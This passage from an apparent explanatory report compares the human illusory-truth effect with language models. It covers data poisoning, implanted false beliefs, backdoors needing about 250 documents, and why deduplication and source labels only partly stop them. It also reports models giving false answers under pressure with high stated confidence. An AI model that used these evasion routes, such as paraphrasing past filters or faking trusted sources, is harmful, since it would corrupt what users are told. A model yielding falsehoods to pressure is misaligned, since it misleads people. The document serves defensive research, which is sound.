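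Marking the earlier claims as doubtful may work better than adding a correction. When Dutta and colleagues replaced the assertions in 167 saved conversations with quotations explicitly described as unverified, false answers fell from 70 to 13. Nearly all of the improvement came from Llama, where false answers fell by about 58 percentage points, compared with 4 for Qwen 3.5 4B. Kwon found that the word "reportedly" in an agent's memory gave almost no protection, so a label may need to make clear that nobody has checked the claim.

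A developer can't rely on a model's stated confidence to show when it needs correcting. In an analysis of two of the models, 123 of 124 false answers given under pressure came with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Correcting a model's answers also may not correct its decisions. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, the false capitals continued to affect choices in a game after the models could again name the right city. Tests of corrections should therefore include a task that uses the fact.

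### Paying people and giving models time to reason

Paying people to be accurate does not seem to reduce the effect. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes experiments in which participants could earn a $1 bonus for accuracy. The researchers suspected people had forgotten the bonus in the first experiment, so they reminded them repeatedly in the second, but the result did not change. The bonus did not help people who tended to think analytically any more than it helped others. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) cite another experiment, by Speckmann and Unkelbach, in which the effect also persisted despite payment.

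Giving a model more reasoning time differs from offering people a bonus, though the two are sometimes treated as equivalent. A bonus motivates people to try harder but lets them decide how, while more reasoning gives a model extra computation, which helped against wrong examples in mathematics problems.

Brashier's experiments suggest why extra time may not be enough. In the first, participants took an average of 5.6 seconds to rate a statement's truth and 4.1 seconds to rate how interesting it was. If the extra time had caused the benefit of rating truth, it should also have helped with facts they did not know, but it didn't. A model trained to believe a falsehood is in a similar position to someone who doesn't know the fact.

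Longer reasoning barely weakened the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted, even when they told the model to think aloud for a full working day. They suggest that training for reasoning doesn't reward models for criticising their deeply held beliefs.

Rewarding a model during training for detecting its own false beliefs would be closer to paying people for accuracy. The nearest equivalent in a prompt is probably to say that the answer must be true. When Fastowski and Kasneci did this, it helped GPT-4o much more than Mistral-7B. Such a request can help only if the model can still produce the right answer and has some indication that the user doesn't want it to copy the prompt.

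### When a human remedy should carry over

Some remedies make people rely less on how easy a statement is to process, but there is no particular reason to expect these to work on models. Copies of a statement in a prompt or in training data can make it easier to predict without the model detecting that it is familiar and treating that familiarity as evidence of truth. Warnings probably work on models simply because developers train them to follow instructions.

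The analogy is more useful for designing tests. Separating known from unknown facts, as Brashier did, shows what a fresh-context check can and can't do. Comparing repeated with new statements shows whether a defence counters repetition or makes the model distrust statements in general. Research on people has used a delay of several days, and the equivalent for models is to remove the repeated text and the warning from the prompt and see what effect remains.

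The analogy is misleading where models and people have different weaknesses. People tend to hold on to a falsehood after a correction, while Dutta's small models gave it up readily and then accepted the next falsehood. Developers can also control everything a model reads before it forms any beliefs, which nobody can do with a person.

### Removing duplicates

The most direct way to limit repetition is to delete the copies. Exact duplicates are easy to find, because a computer can reduce each document to a short code and delete any document whose code it has already seen. Changing a single character produces a different code, so developers also look for documents that share many short sequences of words. A common measure is:

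similarity = sequences found in both texts ÷ sequences found in either text

For example, the sentence "Professional bakers always bake their cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit" contains eight three-word sequences. If a copy begins with "Most" instead of "Professional", the two texts share seven of their nine distinct sequences, so their similarity is 78%. A filter with a threshold of 70% would delete one of the texts.

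The sentence "In a commercial bakery, cakes go into an oven at 450 degrees" makes nearly the same claim. It shares only "at 450 degrees" with the original, one sequence out of 17, so the similarity is 6%. A threshold low enough to catch this paraphrase would also delete many unrelated documents that contain a common phrase.

Deleting near-copies would therefore stop the easiest attacks but not stronger ones. It would catch a campaign that posts 40 short comments thousands of times each, while missing most of the 40,000 different documents that Slocum and colleagues used to implant a belief. Backdoors that need only about 250 documents are also hard to catch this way if each document starts with a different piece of ordinary text.

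A filter could compare meanings instead of words, but it might then delete independent reports that agree. To avoid that, the developer needs to know where each document came from.

### Recording sources and learning which to trust

Models usually learn without that information. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge information from different sources, found the task difficult for them. The paper points out that models train on text with no record of its origin, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by style. They also rarely see several documents on one subject together during training. An attacker who can imitate the style of a reliable source would then gain much of that source's influence on the model.

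The main experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a model can learn from a source's track record. They put one of two random strings in front of each statement about a meaningless name, as a source label. Statements with the first label always agreed with a separate set of questions and answers about the same names, while those with the second label never did. For instance, the second label might appear before the statement that "abc" was Socrates, but the answers about "abc" would not fit Socrates.

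The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, using the same two labels but no questions or answers. Afterwards, the model answered questions better about the new names that came with the reliable label. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned from each source. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and was first noticeable at 1 billion parameters.

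Two findings limit how well this could work as a defence. The effect weakened as the model processed more examples in each training step and effectively disappeared when it processed all of them at once, although the model then learned less of everything. Ordinary pretraining uses many examples per step. On direct questions about whom a name referred to, statements with a new label did even better than those with the reliable one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. If that held more generally, an attacker could avoid a bad reputation by starting a new website.

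Attackers can also exploit a trusted label. When one label was right 95% of the time and the other was wrong 95% of the time, the model adopted false statements with the trusted label more than true statements with the distrusted one. Someone who placed a false claim in a trusted source could then do more damage than if the model had ignored sources.

Later research tested source information on real text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text for most of training, then omitting the addresses for the last 10% so the model would also work without them. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could then steer the model's behaviour. Scrambled addresses worked too, which suggests the main benefit came from showing the model which documents belong together.

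A model would need that kind of grouping to treat a hundred articles from one publisher as one source. But the experiment doesn't show that models use it to discount repeated claims, and sites with different web addresses can share an origin. For example, training on the addresses of the Pravda network's sites could make them look like 150 publishers. A developer would also have to record who runs each site.

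Source information can also make a model worse at other tasks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, adding this information improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not short ones. A model that has learned to rely on labels gets less practice at inferring what kind of text it is reading, and a short prompt contains few clues.

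To test directly whether source labels protect against repetition, researchers could train several models on the same 100 paraphrases of a false claim. One model would see no source labels, another would see the same label on every document, and a third would see 100 different labels. If source labels help a model discount copies, the model that saw a single label should believe the claim least. A fourth model, trained on 100 documents from one source falsely labelled as coming from many, would show how much of the protection an attacker could remove by faking the labels.
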